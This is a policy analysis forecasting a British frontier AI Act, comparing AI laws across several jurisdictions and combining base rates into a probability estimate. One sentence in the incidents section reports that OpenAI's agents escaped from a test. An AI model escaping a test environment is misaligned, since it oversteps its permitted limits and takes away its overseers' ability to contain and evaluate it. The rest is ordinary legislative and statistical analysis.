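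| Place | First proposal | Outcome | Months | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | April 2021 | AI Act signed June 2024 | 38 | Apply since August 2025; other parts of the Act postponed |
| South Korea | July 2021 | Framework law promulgated January 2025 | 42 | Apply since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
| Canada | June 2022 | Bill lapsed January 2025 | 31 | None |
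| US Congress | July 2023 | No law | 41 so far | None |
| California | February 2024 | First bill vetoed, second signed September 2025 | 19 | Apply since January 2026 |
| Illinois | February 2025 | Signed July 2026 | 17 | From January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| New York | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | 9 | From January 2027 |

Five of the seven legislatures (71%) have passed an AI law, and in three of them the duties on developers already apply. The median time for the five laws is 19 months. If the other two, Canada and the US Congress, are counted as censored cases, the Kaplan–Meier median is 38 months, close to the 37 months for British technology promises. The match is partly luck, because with so few cases the median is the time taken by one of them, the EU.

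### The EU and South Korea

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. National governments and the European Parliament were still working on the text when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. They agreed on the whole Act 13 months after ChatGPT appeared. Rules on frontier AI can come quickly if a suitable bill is already going through the legislature, and the AI clause in Britain's cyber security bill was also added this way.

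Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must now keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. CSIS points out that these duties are broadly worded. A voluntary code of practice spells out the details.

The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. Its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, a month after Narayan told MPs that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had early access by law. He may still be right, because the Commission has no general right to test models before release.

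Members of South Korea's National Assembly had proposed AI bills with some binding duties by July 2021, but these lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The new Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it in December 2024, 12 days after impeaching the president. Both main parties and the science ministry supported it. The law requires companies to label AI-generated content and developers of the largest models to manage the models' risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer.

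### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's parliament works much like Britain's, which makes its failure to pass an AI bill especially relevant. In June 2022 the Liberal government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a bill that would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have put duties on the makers of "high-impact" systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. In autumn 2023, with the bill already before Parliament, the responsible minister proposed extensive changes, including rules for general-purpose models.

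The bill was still in committee in the House of Commons, the first chamber to consider it, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament in January 2025. An election followed in April, so a new government would have had to start again.

Canada's bill faced several problems also seen in Britain. The policy was unfinished when the bill was introduced, the bill covered a second contested subject, and the prime minister left. Unlike Labour, the Liberals also lacked a majority. But a majority wouldn't have settled what the bill should require, and Labour's planned comprehensive bill on safety and copyright would also have combined two contested subjects.

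### Three American states

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, was the most demanding of the state bills. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and companies renting out large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from the industry.

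Newsom objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could "give the public a false sense of security". But Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, also concentrates on the largest models. Its lighter burden on companies probably explains his change of mind better than its scope does. After the veto he had also commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and favoured transparency.

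Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework, a document that describes the severe risks a model might pose and what the company does about them. Developers must also report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It has applied since January 2026, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley.

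New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul held it for six months and signed it only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's briefing, quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the law close to California's.

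Illinois is the first state to require large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk SLG reported. A demanding requirement can therefore pass, at least where two other states have already set most of the rules.

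All three states limit their main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which roughly matches Labour's "handful of companies". But it isn't always clear which companies are covered. CSIS, using outside estimates of the computing power used to train each model, concluded that California's law would cover only OpenAI and xAI. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered by the Illinois law. Developers rarely publish the training figures needed to tell who is covered, so a British bill with a similar threshold would need a way to obtain them.

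### The US Congress

In July 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, predicted a package of AI legislation within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, but none followed. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame his decision to do much of the work in private, though they are not neutral, having objected to the private meetings at the time. A simpler explanation is that Republicans held the House while Democrats held the Senate and the presidency. Congress passed fewer bills in that two-year term than in any since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024).

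Republicans took control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress in January 2025, and their main legislative effort on AI that year was to preempt, or override, state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws but dropped it from a budget bill. A similar measure proposed for a defence bill also failed to win over Democrats, and some prominent Republicans criticised it, according to an article republished by the office of Rep. Lieu, a Democratic congressman.

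The federal bills that would bind developers also include preemption of state law as a trade-off. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state rules on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it too.

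The sponsors spent seven weeks reworking the draft and narrowing its preemption, then introduced the bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors but no progress beyond referral to two House committees.

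Senators were working on a separate draft by September. It would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but also override state laws. In the same week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

All of these bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and both candidates to lead the Senate are under pressure to act on AI. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asks for a plan on the first day and estimates that Democrats will probably hold up to 56 Senate seats. Most bills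 need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A federal law before 2029 therefore needs Republican votes, and almost certainly President Trump's consent.

### How rarely a bill in Congress becomes law

Congress's general record is far worse than Parliament's. Based on figures in LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, members introduced 113,248 measures in the eight Congresses from 2009 to 2024, and 2,539 (2.2%) completed the process. In the 2023–24 Congress, the share was 1.4%.

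Both figures are somewhat too low, because the totals appear to include resolutions, most of which can't become law, and LegiScan seems to miss some Acts. For 2017–18, LegiScan counts 338 completed measures and Legis1 counts 443, which would raise that Congress's rate from 2.5% to 3.3%. A sensible starting estimate is that 2% to 4% of bills become law. Most of the rest stop in committee. Time reported in 2014 that on average only 9.4% of bills got through committee, and the FRONTIER Act had not done so.

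This rate is closer to that of British private member's bills, at about 4%, than to that of bills named in a King's Speech, at about 75%, and the first is the better comparison. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, many do so to make a point, and the president can't introduce one at all. A serious bill with sponsors from both parties should do better than 2% to 4%, but it's unclear from these totals how much better.

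The law firm Steptoe (2026) keeps a selective list of US federal bills, last updated in February. The only AI law on it is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. As in Britain, legislators acted on sexual deepfakes before agreeing on any duties for companies that build AI models.

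### Who proposed the bills, and under what system

None of the seven places combines a parliamentary system with a single-party majority government, as Britain does, so none is a direct precedent for Labour.

| System | Places | With a law |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament with a single-party majority | None | – |
| Parliament with a single-party minority | Canada | 0 of 1 |
| Law-making shared among many parties | EU | 1 of 1 |
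| Separate executive and legislature | South Korea, California, New York, Illinois, US Congress | 4 of 5 |

Labour's position most resembles that of the three American states, where Democrats held the governorship and both houses when the AI laws passed. Republicans had the same control in Washington in 2025 and 2026 but did not pass an AI law, so control mattered only if the party's leaders wanted one. Coalitions generally keep fewer of their election promises than single-party governments do, yet the EU passed its law even though it had to win over a Parliament without a majority party and most of 27 governments. South Korea also passed one, although the opposition controlled the Assembly.

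Governments proposed two of the bills, and one of them, the EU's, became law. Individual legislators started the other four laws, although such bills nearly always fail in Britain. American executives cannot introduce bills, so their support shows up at the end of the process. Newsom vetoed the bill he disliked and signed one that followed his own report, while Hochul bargained for changes. In South Korea, the ministry backed the members' bills. No legislature forced any of the five laws on an unwilling executive.

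### How the laws shrank

CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. None of the later state bills it compared includes California's shutdown requirement. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to Senate Bill 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also lost its outside evaluation requirement, along with its whistleblower protections.

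New York's RAISE Act changed considerably after the legislature voted for it. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that developers must still report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish safety plans, but no longer have to publish a plan before releasing a model.

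A forecaster who counted only whether a bill passed would treat the June 2025 version and the March 2026 law as the same success. By the academic standard, most of these laws would probably count as partly kept promises.

The provisions that survived are fairly uniform. CSIS found that six state bills, the EU's code, a set of international commitments and a proposal by Anthropic share the same core of a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. Peter Kyle's February 2024 promise of a statutory code that would make companies share their test information was no more ambitious. The powers British MPs asked for in *Guardrails for growth*, such as the power to restrict or halt a release, are closer to the proposals that failed in California, although the Senate draft of September 2026 suggests such powers are back on the agenda.

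### Postponement after enactment

The AI Act sets its own starting dates, so postponing them required another law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 because preparations for the high-risk rules were behind schedule. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

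Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028. These delays affect thousands of ordinary businesses. But National Law Review warns against reading the change as a broad pause. The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which affect a few large companies, stayed in place. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

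Delays to the other laws have been smaller. New York's amendments put off enforcement until January 2027, and South Korea's government promised at least a year without fines. Illinois scheduled its duties in stages from the start, with disclosure and whistleblower duties beginning in January 2027 and framework and audit duties a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law began on time. Three of the five places softened or delayed some duty after enactment, but none has abandoned its law the way Britain abandoned its age checks.

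British ministers were able to drop those checks without a vote. When an Act sets a fixed date, as in the EU, a government that wants more time must at least ask legislators for it openly.

### What carries over to Britain

The American states show that a narrow law on frontier developers can pass in under two years and start soon afterwards. The duties in California's law applied three months after the governor signed it, partly because the law mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, and could begin without a new regulator. The five new British regimes, none of which started within four years of the promise, required more work from officials. A British law limited to the common core might start faster than they did, but one with testing powers and a licensing system probably wouldn't.

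The speed of the state legislatures is a weaker guide to Britain's. Their bills could pass because a determined senator was able to bring one to a vote, and the governor then had to sign or reject it in public. A British backbencher seldom gets that far. Ministers decide whether there is a bill, and they don't have to explain why there isn't one. After Newsom's veto, legislators could draw on his reasons and his expert report when they wrote the next bill. The only comparable document to come out of Labour's delays is the committee report of November 2026, which ministers did not commission.

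Laws elsewhere could raise the pressure on British ministers by giving them text to copy and weakening the claim that a single jurisdiction can't act alone. Companies that already write safety frameworks for California would spend little more to file them in London. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Together, those states are in a stronger position than Britain, because a developer can more easily withhold a model from Britain than from 40% of its home market. California also has the advantage that most of the leading companies are based there.

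The same laws could also reduce the pressure on Britain to legislate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework. British officials and the public can read a safety framework published for California without Britain passing a law, and a minister who prefers to wait can say that the companies are already regulated. But the incident reports go to American and EU authorities, and none of these laws gives Britain's AI Security Institute a right to test models, which is what ministers first planned to legislate for.

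A federal law in the United States would probably matter more to British ministers than anything the states do, because their argument against acting alone depends heavily on American companies and policy. If Congress passed one in the first half of 2027, it would come before departments bid to have bills included in the British parliamentary session expected to open in May 2028. If Congress failed again, Burnham's preferred international agreement would be harder to reach and ministers would have another reason to wait. A weak federal law that overrode the states could be worse for supporters of a British bill than none, since it might remove the California and Illinois duties they cite as proof that such rules work.

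## Combining the base rates into a forecast

The rates collected so far run from about 4% for a private member's bill to 86% for a British governing party's manifesto pledge, so picking a single rate could justify almost any forecast for Labour's AI pledge. Using several rates and showing the arithmetic is safer. Some of the inputs below come from counts, and those labelled "illustrative" are judgements, which readers can replace with their own numbers if they disagree.

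### Two questions with exact rules

Two people can give the same probability but have different events in mind, so forecasting platforms publish rules for settling each question. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, which asked a crowd of forecasters about AI laws in 2025, is a useful model. To count, a law had to name AI explicitly and create binding requirements. Executive orders, research funding, and general privacy or cyber security laws that merely affected AI did not count.

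For Britain, the question needs splitting in two.

- Will a dedicated frontier AI Act receive Royal Assent? The answer is yes if the Act's long title, the opening statement of its purpose, mentions AI, and at least one whole Part sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models or requires ministers to set them. If the Act is too short to have Parts, most of it must do this.
- Will any Act passed since the July 2024 election give a minister or regulator the power to impose duties on those developers? The wording of the Act decides this, whatever ministers say they plan to do with it. An Act that imposes such duties directly also counts.

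An Act on both safety and copyright, like the one Peter Kyle planned, would count as a yes to the first question. An Act that only made the AI Security Institute independent would not count as a yes to either question. A power over data centres would not count just because an AI company owns a data centre.

Each question has two deadlines: 31 December 2027, and the dissolution of Parliament before the next general election, which must come by August 2029. An Act counts as passed on the day it receives Royal Assent, even if none of its provisions are in force.

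### Why 86% is the wrong number

The British figure of 86% counts partly kept pledges and pledges that needed no law, so it doesn't measure how often governments turn pledges into law.

The 86% is also a probability as of election day. In July 2024 it would have applied to both the AI pledge and the ban on making sexual deepfakes, which were in the same sentence of the manifesto. Parliament passed the ban within a year. Ministers have since missed three of their own dates for the AI bill, and a forecast that still gives the bill 86% does not account for those missed dates.

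Correcting the 86% for each fault would require data that the pledge studies don't publish, such as what share of the promises that need an Act a government has kept by its third year. Building new estimates from records that match the question more closely is easier.

### The route through a King's Speech

A government bill normally has to be announced, introduced and passed. In the four recent sessions with full counts, ministers introduced 119 of the 143 bills they had announced (83%), and at most 98 of those 119 (82%) passed before the session ended. A bill named in a King's Speech therefore has at most a 69% chance of passing in that session.

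Nobody has announced a frontier AI bill, so the chain also needs a probability for that first step. Neither of this parliament's two King's Speeches, in 2024 and 2026, named such a bill, but two speeches are too few to put the chance for the next one at zero.

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician, worked out in the eighteenth century how to handle such cases. If something has happened s times in n trials, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it happens next time is

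(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If a coin has been tossed once and landed heads, the estimated chance of heads on the next toss is 67%. The estimate moves towards the observed rate as tosses accumulate.

Neither of the first two speeches named a bill, so the rule gives a chance of (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25%, for the speech expected in May 2027. If that speech names no bill either, the estimate for May 2028 falls to (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%. The chance that at least one of the two names a bill is 1 − (0.75 × 0.80), or 40%. A speech in May 2029 would come too late to help. The 40% is illustrative because, with only two observations, it comes mostly from the rule.

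The chain then gives 40% × 69%, or about 27%, by the next election.

The earlier deadline is much tighter. A bill introduced on the day of a King's Speech in mid-May 2027 would have about 230 days before the end of the year, and the estimated median passage for recent government bills is 221 days. Ministers introduce most bills after that day, which leaves less time. If, for illustration, a quarter of the introduced bills finished in time, the combined probability would be 25% × 83% × 25%, or about 5%.

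### The count of technology promises

Seven of the 13 manifesto promises to regulate technology since 2015 led to an Act. Six of those Acts received Royal Assent before the next election, and the Online Safety Act passed one parliament late. The question is whether a promise becomes law before the next election, so the relevant count is six, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of (6 + 1) / (13 + 2), or 47%.

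This number is based on only 13 cases, so it is very uncertain, as the earlier interval of 29% to 77% for the full count shows. Laplace's rule prevents a short record from producing a 0% or a 100%, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. But a forecaster who ignores the 13 cases still has to give a number, and will have less to base it on.

The other, more damaging objection is that the 47% covers a whole five-year parliament, and only 31 months of this one are left. Over the full 60 months, 53% of promises remain without an Act. If the chance of an Act were the same every month for each remaining promise, the share without one after 31 months would be 0.53 raised to the power 31/60, or 72%. That leaves a 28% chance of an Act by the election, and the same method gives 12% for the 12 months to the end of 2027.

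Even that flatters the AI pledge. All six successes came within the first 23 months.

### Twenty-nine months without a bill

The survival estimate in the section on how long enactment takes was 28% for a technology promise with no Act at month 29. But the AI pledge also has no bill, and none of the eight promises with neither a bill nor an Act at that point was seen to become law by month 60.

The survival method, taken literally, gives the AI pledge a 0% chance of becoming law. Laplace's rule turns zero Acts from eight promises into 10%, but it gives the same 10% for the next year as for the next two and a half years, which can't be right. Counting months instead of promises fixes this. The record covers six of the eight promises for all 31 months, the one on online advertising for 10 and the one on police biometrics for 26, a total of 222 months of waiting. Adding one imaginary Act gives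 a rate of 1 in 222, or 0.45% a month. That is a 13% chance of an Act within 31 months and a 5% chance within 12.

The imaginary Act is a convention. Half an Act would be as easy to defend and would give about 7% by the election.

### Which class is the right one?

The results so far range from 13% to 28% for the same event and deadline. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century with the example of a consumptive Englishman aged 50, whose chance of living to 61 depends on whether one counts him among Englishmen, consumptives or men of 50. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that most serious accounts of probability run into some version of it, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

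If every probability is conditional on something, as Hájek proposes, then "28% given a technology promise" and "13% given a promise with no bill at month 29" can both be correct, and neither has to be the one true probability. A forecaster still has to decide which one to act on, and Hájek concedes that he has no solution to that.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, advises choosing a reference class broad enough to yield meaningful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the case being forecast. No class meets both conditions well for the AI pledge. The class most similar to it, Labour promises to regulate frontier AI, has only one member.

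*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, draws on Tetlock's long forecasting tournaments and reports that the best forecasters seldom rely on one reference class. They look at a question from several angles and combine the results, as this forecast does. The weights are illustrative. The route through a King's Speech gets 40% because it follows how laws are made, and the waiting time gets 40% because it is the only estimate that takes into account that there is no bill. The count of promises gets less because it ignores when the successes came.

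| Estimate | Weight | By end of 2027 | By next election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route through a King's Speech | 40% | 5% | 27% |
| Count of technology promises | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| Waiting time with no bill | 40% | 5% | 13% |
| Weighted average | – | 7% | 22% |

### Is AI too different for any of these?

A critic could reject all three estimates because AI is unlike broadband, gambling or pornography, and some of the differences are real. The AI Security Institute told Burnham that companies now use AI to build their next models and that this is speeding up development. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

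Flyvbjerg calls the general form of this objection "uniqueness bias", because planners of projects that overran nearly always believed theirs was a special case. The method was first used in practice in 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost £320 million. Past rail projects suggested that they would need £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. A shortened version of the network eventually cost £776 million, so the estimate based on past projects was also too low, but closer than the promoters' own.

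Daniel Kahneman describes a similar mistake of his own in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). His team was writing a school textbook and expected to finish in about two years. When asked about comparable teams, one member recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team took eight years, and the ministry of education never used the book.

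None of this proves that AI is a normal case, but anyone who claims it is different should say which way that moves the forecast and by how much. AI's speed probably makes a law more likely, while the fact that most developers are American or Chinese makes one less likely. In the seven places that have tried to pass laws on AI developers, the estimated median wait was 38 months, against 37 for British technology promises. So AI's novelty alone is no reason to change the 22%, though particular facts about AI can be.

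### Adjusting for current evidence

Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), recommend starting from the distribution of outcomes in the reference class and moving towards one's own view of the case only as far as that kind of judgement has proved reliable. British lawyers' judgement on this question has a short and discouraging record. In *UK tech and digital regulatory policy in 2026* (2025), the law firm Taylor Wessing admits that its first prediction for 2025, that Britain would get AI legislation, was wrong. The firm had based the prediction partly on rumours that the outgoing Conservative government had already drafted a bill. It also says the 2024 King's Speech announced an AI bill, but the speech named none.

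Taylor Wessing then predicted some form of AI legislation for 2026, probably narrower and aimed at removing legal barriers to test schemes. This prediction was much closer to what ministers were saying at the time, and it was also more accurate, since the May 2026 speech included a bill on regulatory sandboxes.

Odds make the size of an adjustment explicit. A probability of 22% is odds of 0.22 to 0.78, or 0.28. The rule for updating, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

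new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the Act eventually passes than if it doesn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and one below 1 lowers them. The three ratios below are illustrative.

The strongest evidence against an Act is what ministers have said. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants to agree international principles first, which fits earlier government statements. In November 2025 a minister told peers that she could not confirm the timing of any such bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). When asked again about AI legislation in July 2026, the government pointed to its regulation for growth bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). President Trump's opposition is an obstacle to the international route. Hours before Burnham asked the United Nations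 General Assembly for a single set of global standards, Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

But governments that did legislate also spent years saying little, and the Online Safety Act began as a promise of "proposals". Statements like these seem about half as likely from a government that will pass an Act as from one that won't, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. The ratio applies once to all of them together, because they express one position and applying it to each would count the same reluctance three or four times.

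The AI clause in the cyber security bill gets 0.8, because ministers who can already make rules have less need of an Act.

Most of the evidence on the other side arrived in the last few weeks: the committee report calling for a bill, the institute's warning letter, the new Cabinet committee on AI, and Burnham's admission that safeguards might have to start before the G20 summit in November 2027. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) suggests that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, his timeline could shift dramatically. Ministers who will never legislate also set up committees, but they have less reason to publish a letter saying that AI may outrun human control. This evidence gets a ratio of 2.

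The ratios multiply to 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. This lowers the odds of a dedicated Act by the election from 0.28 to 0.22, and the probability from 22% to 18%.

Burnham's preferred order lowers the forecast for the end of 2027 much more, because the summit that is supposed to come first takes place six weeks before that deadline. Changing the ratio from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the product 0.4 and lowers the forecast from 7% to 3%.

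Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, which is not quite true here. The clause and the new Cabinet committee may both reflect the same rising worry in government, in which case the clause is weaker evidence against an Act than its ratio of 0.8 implies.

### One incident could change everything

The base rates come from a period in which no AI system did serious public harm in Britain. Parliament could pass an Act within weeks of a disaster plainly caused by a frontier model, as it did to create the register of overseas property owners after Russia invaded Ukraine.

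That case had a published draft bill, and frontier AI has none. Scandals also have a mixed record of producing legislation. After Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about her death, a white paper followed within three months but an Act took almost five years, and the collapse of Carillion has not led to an Act. AI has already had its own incidents, and ministers responded to two of them with steps short of a bill. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in the summer, ministers set up a specialist team. Barker reports that in early December, after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the AI minister advised people to open a second bank account.

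Still, the chance deserves its own term, because an average of past rates can hide a rare event with a large effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an incident grave enough to dominate British politics for weeks, early enough for Parliament to respond before the election, and a 45% chance of a dedicated Act if it happens. Both numbers are illustrative. Then

(0.80 × 18%) + (0.20 × 45%) = 24%

Assuming a 10% chance of such an incident, a 15% chance of an Act within the year if it happens, and a 3% chance if it doesn't, the chance of an Act by the end of 2027 is (0.90 × 3%) + (0.10 × 15%), or about 4%.

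This probably counts some incidents twice, because ordinary scandals already helped to produce a few of the Acts in the base rates. But 45% may be too low for a severe enough event. Ministers might also respond to a disaster with regulations under the AI clause, which are quicker to make than an Act but would not count towards the first question.

### Will any Act give the power?

The answer to the second question is very different because the two Houses only have to settle their last disagreements over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A base rate measured from election day is almost no help for forecasting a government bill at this stage.

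The bill might not receive Royal Assent (1%), the AI clause might be dropped from the final text (2%), or the clause might not cover frontier developers (10%). All three figures are illustrative, and the last risk is by far the most important. The clause easily qualifies on Smith's broad reading. But Telecompaper reports that ministers have a narrower aim for it, and a power to collect information from British hospitals and energy firms about AI incidents would not be enough.

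The chance that the bill alone settles the question is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 87%. Adding the chance that a dedicated Act settles it instead gives 88% by the end of 2027 and 90% by the election.

The probability of "AI regulation" in the weaker sense therefore ends up close to the naive 86%, but only by coincidence. The 86% comes from five governments between 1974 and 1997, while the estimate for the weaker sense comes from the position of a single bill. Someone who used 86% for both questions would have been about right on the weaker sense and very wrong on the stronger one.

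The 10% is also the easiest of these inputs to improve. Once the Act is published, anyone can read the clause and replace the figure with one near 0% or 100%. If lawyers were evenly split on whether the clause applied to frontier developers, the chance by the election would drop from 90% to about 61%.

### How the answer moves

With the values used above, the chance of a dedicated Act by the next election is 24%. The table shows how that chance changes when each input is changed on its own.

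| Input | Value used | Basis | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers name a bill in 2027 or 2028 | 40% | Illustrative | 20% | 20% | 60% | 27% |
| A named bill passes in time | 69% | King's Speech record | 55% | 22% | 90% | 26% |
| Weights of the three estimates | 40/20/40 | Illustrative | All on waiting time | 18% | All on the promise count | 28% |
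| Ratio for ministers' statements | 0.5 | Illustrative | 0.25 | 17% | 1 | 34% |
| Ratio for the AI clause | 0.8 | Illustrative | 0.5 | 19% | 1 | 26% |
| Ratio for recent pressure | 2 | Illustrative | 1 | 17% | 4 | 34% |
| Chance of a grave incident | 20% | Illustrative | 5% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Chance of an Act after one | 45% | Illustrative | 25% | 20% | 70% | 29% |

The choice of reference class changes the forecast by no more than ten points, while the reading of the politics changes it by 17 in each of two rows. This is a concern because the political ratios have the least data behind them of any input, and nobody has measured how often prime ministers who put an international agreement first go on to legislate.

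No single change moves the result above 34% or below 17%. If every judgement except the weights and the ratio for the clause were wrong in the same direction, the result could be as low as 5% or as high as 62%. A sensible summary is about 25%, though any figure from 10% to 40% is defensible.

The next King's Speech will be the most informative single event. If it names a frontier AI bill in May 2027, the chance of an Act by the election should rise to at least 70%, the usual rate for a named bill in its first session. If it doesn't, repeating the calculation from that month gives about 19%. The fall is small because the omission was already likely under the forecast.

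### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts are a useful check because the forecasters did not use this method. Almost all of these forecasts concern the United States, and forecasting platforms do not seem to have asked about a British law on AI developers.

| Question | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US law regulating AI by the end of 2025 (RAND) | Final forecast | 1% |
| US federal bill on AI regulation before 2026 (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 5% |
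| The same | October 2025 | 1% |
| US law, regulation or order requiring safety checks on AI models by January 2029 (Metaculus) | August 2025 | 35% |
| The same | October 2025 | 25% |
| US AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 (Metaculus) | Mid-2026 | 21% |
| The same (Manifold) | 2026 | 26% |
| US AI safety bill becomes law before 2027 (Polymarket) | Mid-2026 | 35% |
| US or UK tax incentives for audited AI models before 2029 (RAND) | Early 2026 | 20% |

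The crowd at the RAND Forecasting Initiative was right that no such law would pass in 2025. This is a weak test of its skill, since anyone who started from the 2% to 4% of measures in Congress that become law would have made nearly the same forecast.

The forecasts with a longer horizon are closer to the British question. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the United States would require safety checks on AI models before January 2029 (*Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). By October the forecast was 25%, according to a page of Metaculus questions. The British estimate of 24% covers a shorter period and counts only an Act of Parliament, while the American question also accepts regulations and executive orders, so 24% looks a little high by comparison. But a British government with a majority can pass the laws it wants, and an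 American party almost never can, which supports a higher estimate for Britain.

The forecasts for 2026 depend as much on the wording of the question as on judgement. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 forecasters and stood at 21% some time after late June, while Manifold's market of the same name stood at 26%. Under Manifold's summary of the rules, a single new safety requirement on any private company that develops or deploys AI is enough, so one incident-reporting rule would qualify. Under rules that loose, the AI clause and its first regulations would count as a yes for Britain.

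CoinRithm's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* shows a Polymarket price of 35%. Metaculus's figure is lower, even though a statute is only one of two ways to satisfy its question. Unless Polymarket's rules are looser, the two numbers can't both be right. The Polymarket price deserves little weight, because the market had taken only $14 in bets in the previous day and one person could move the price with a small bet. By September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the time to act before the midterm elections had essentially run out.

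Only one of the questions mentions Britain. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus forecast was a 20% chance that either country would, by 2029, give tax incentives to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. Incentives don't impose a duty, so they would satisfy neither question here, and 20% seems high for a measure that neither government has made a priority.
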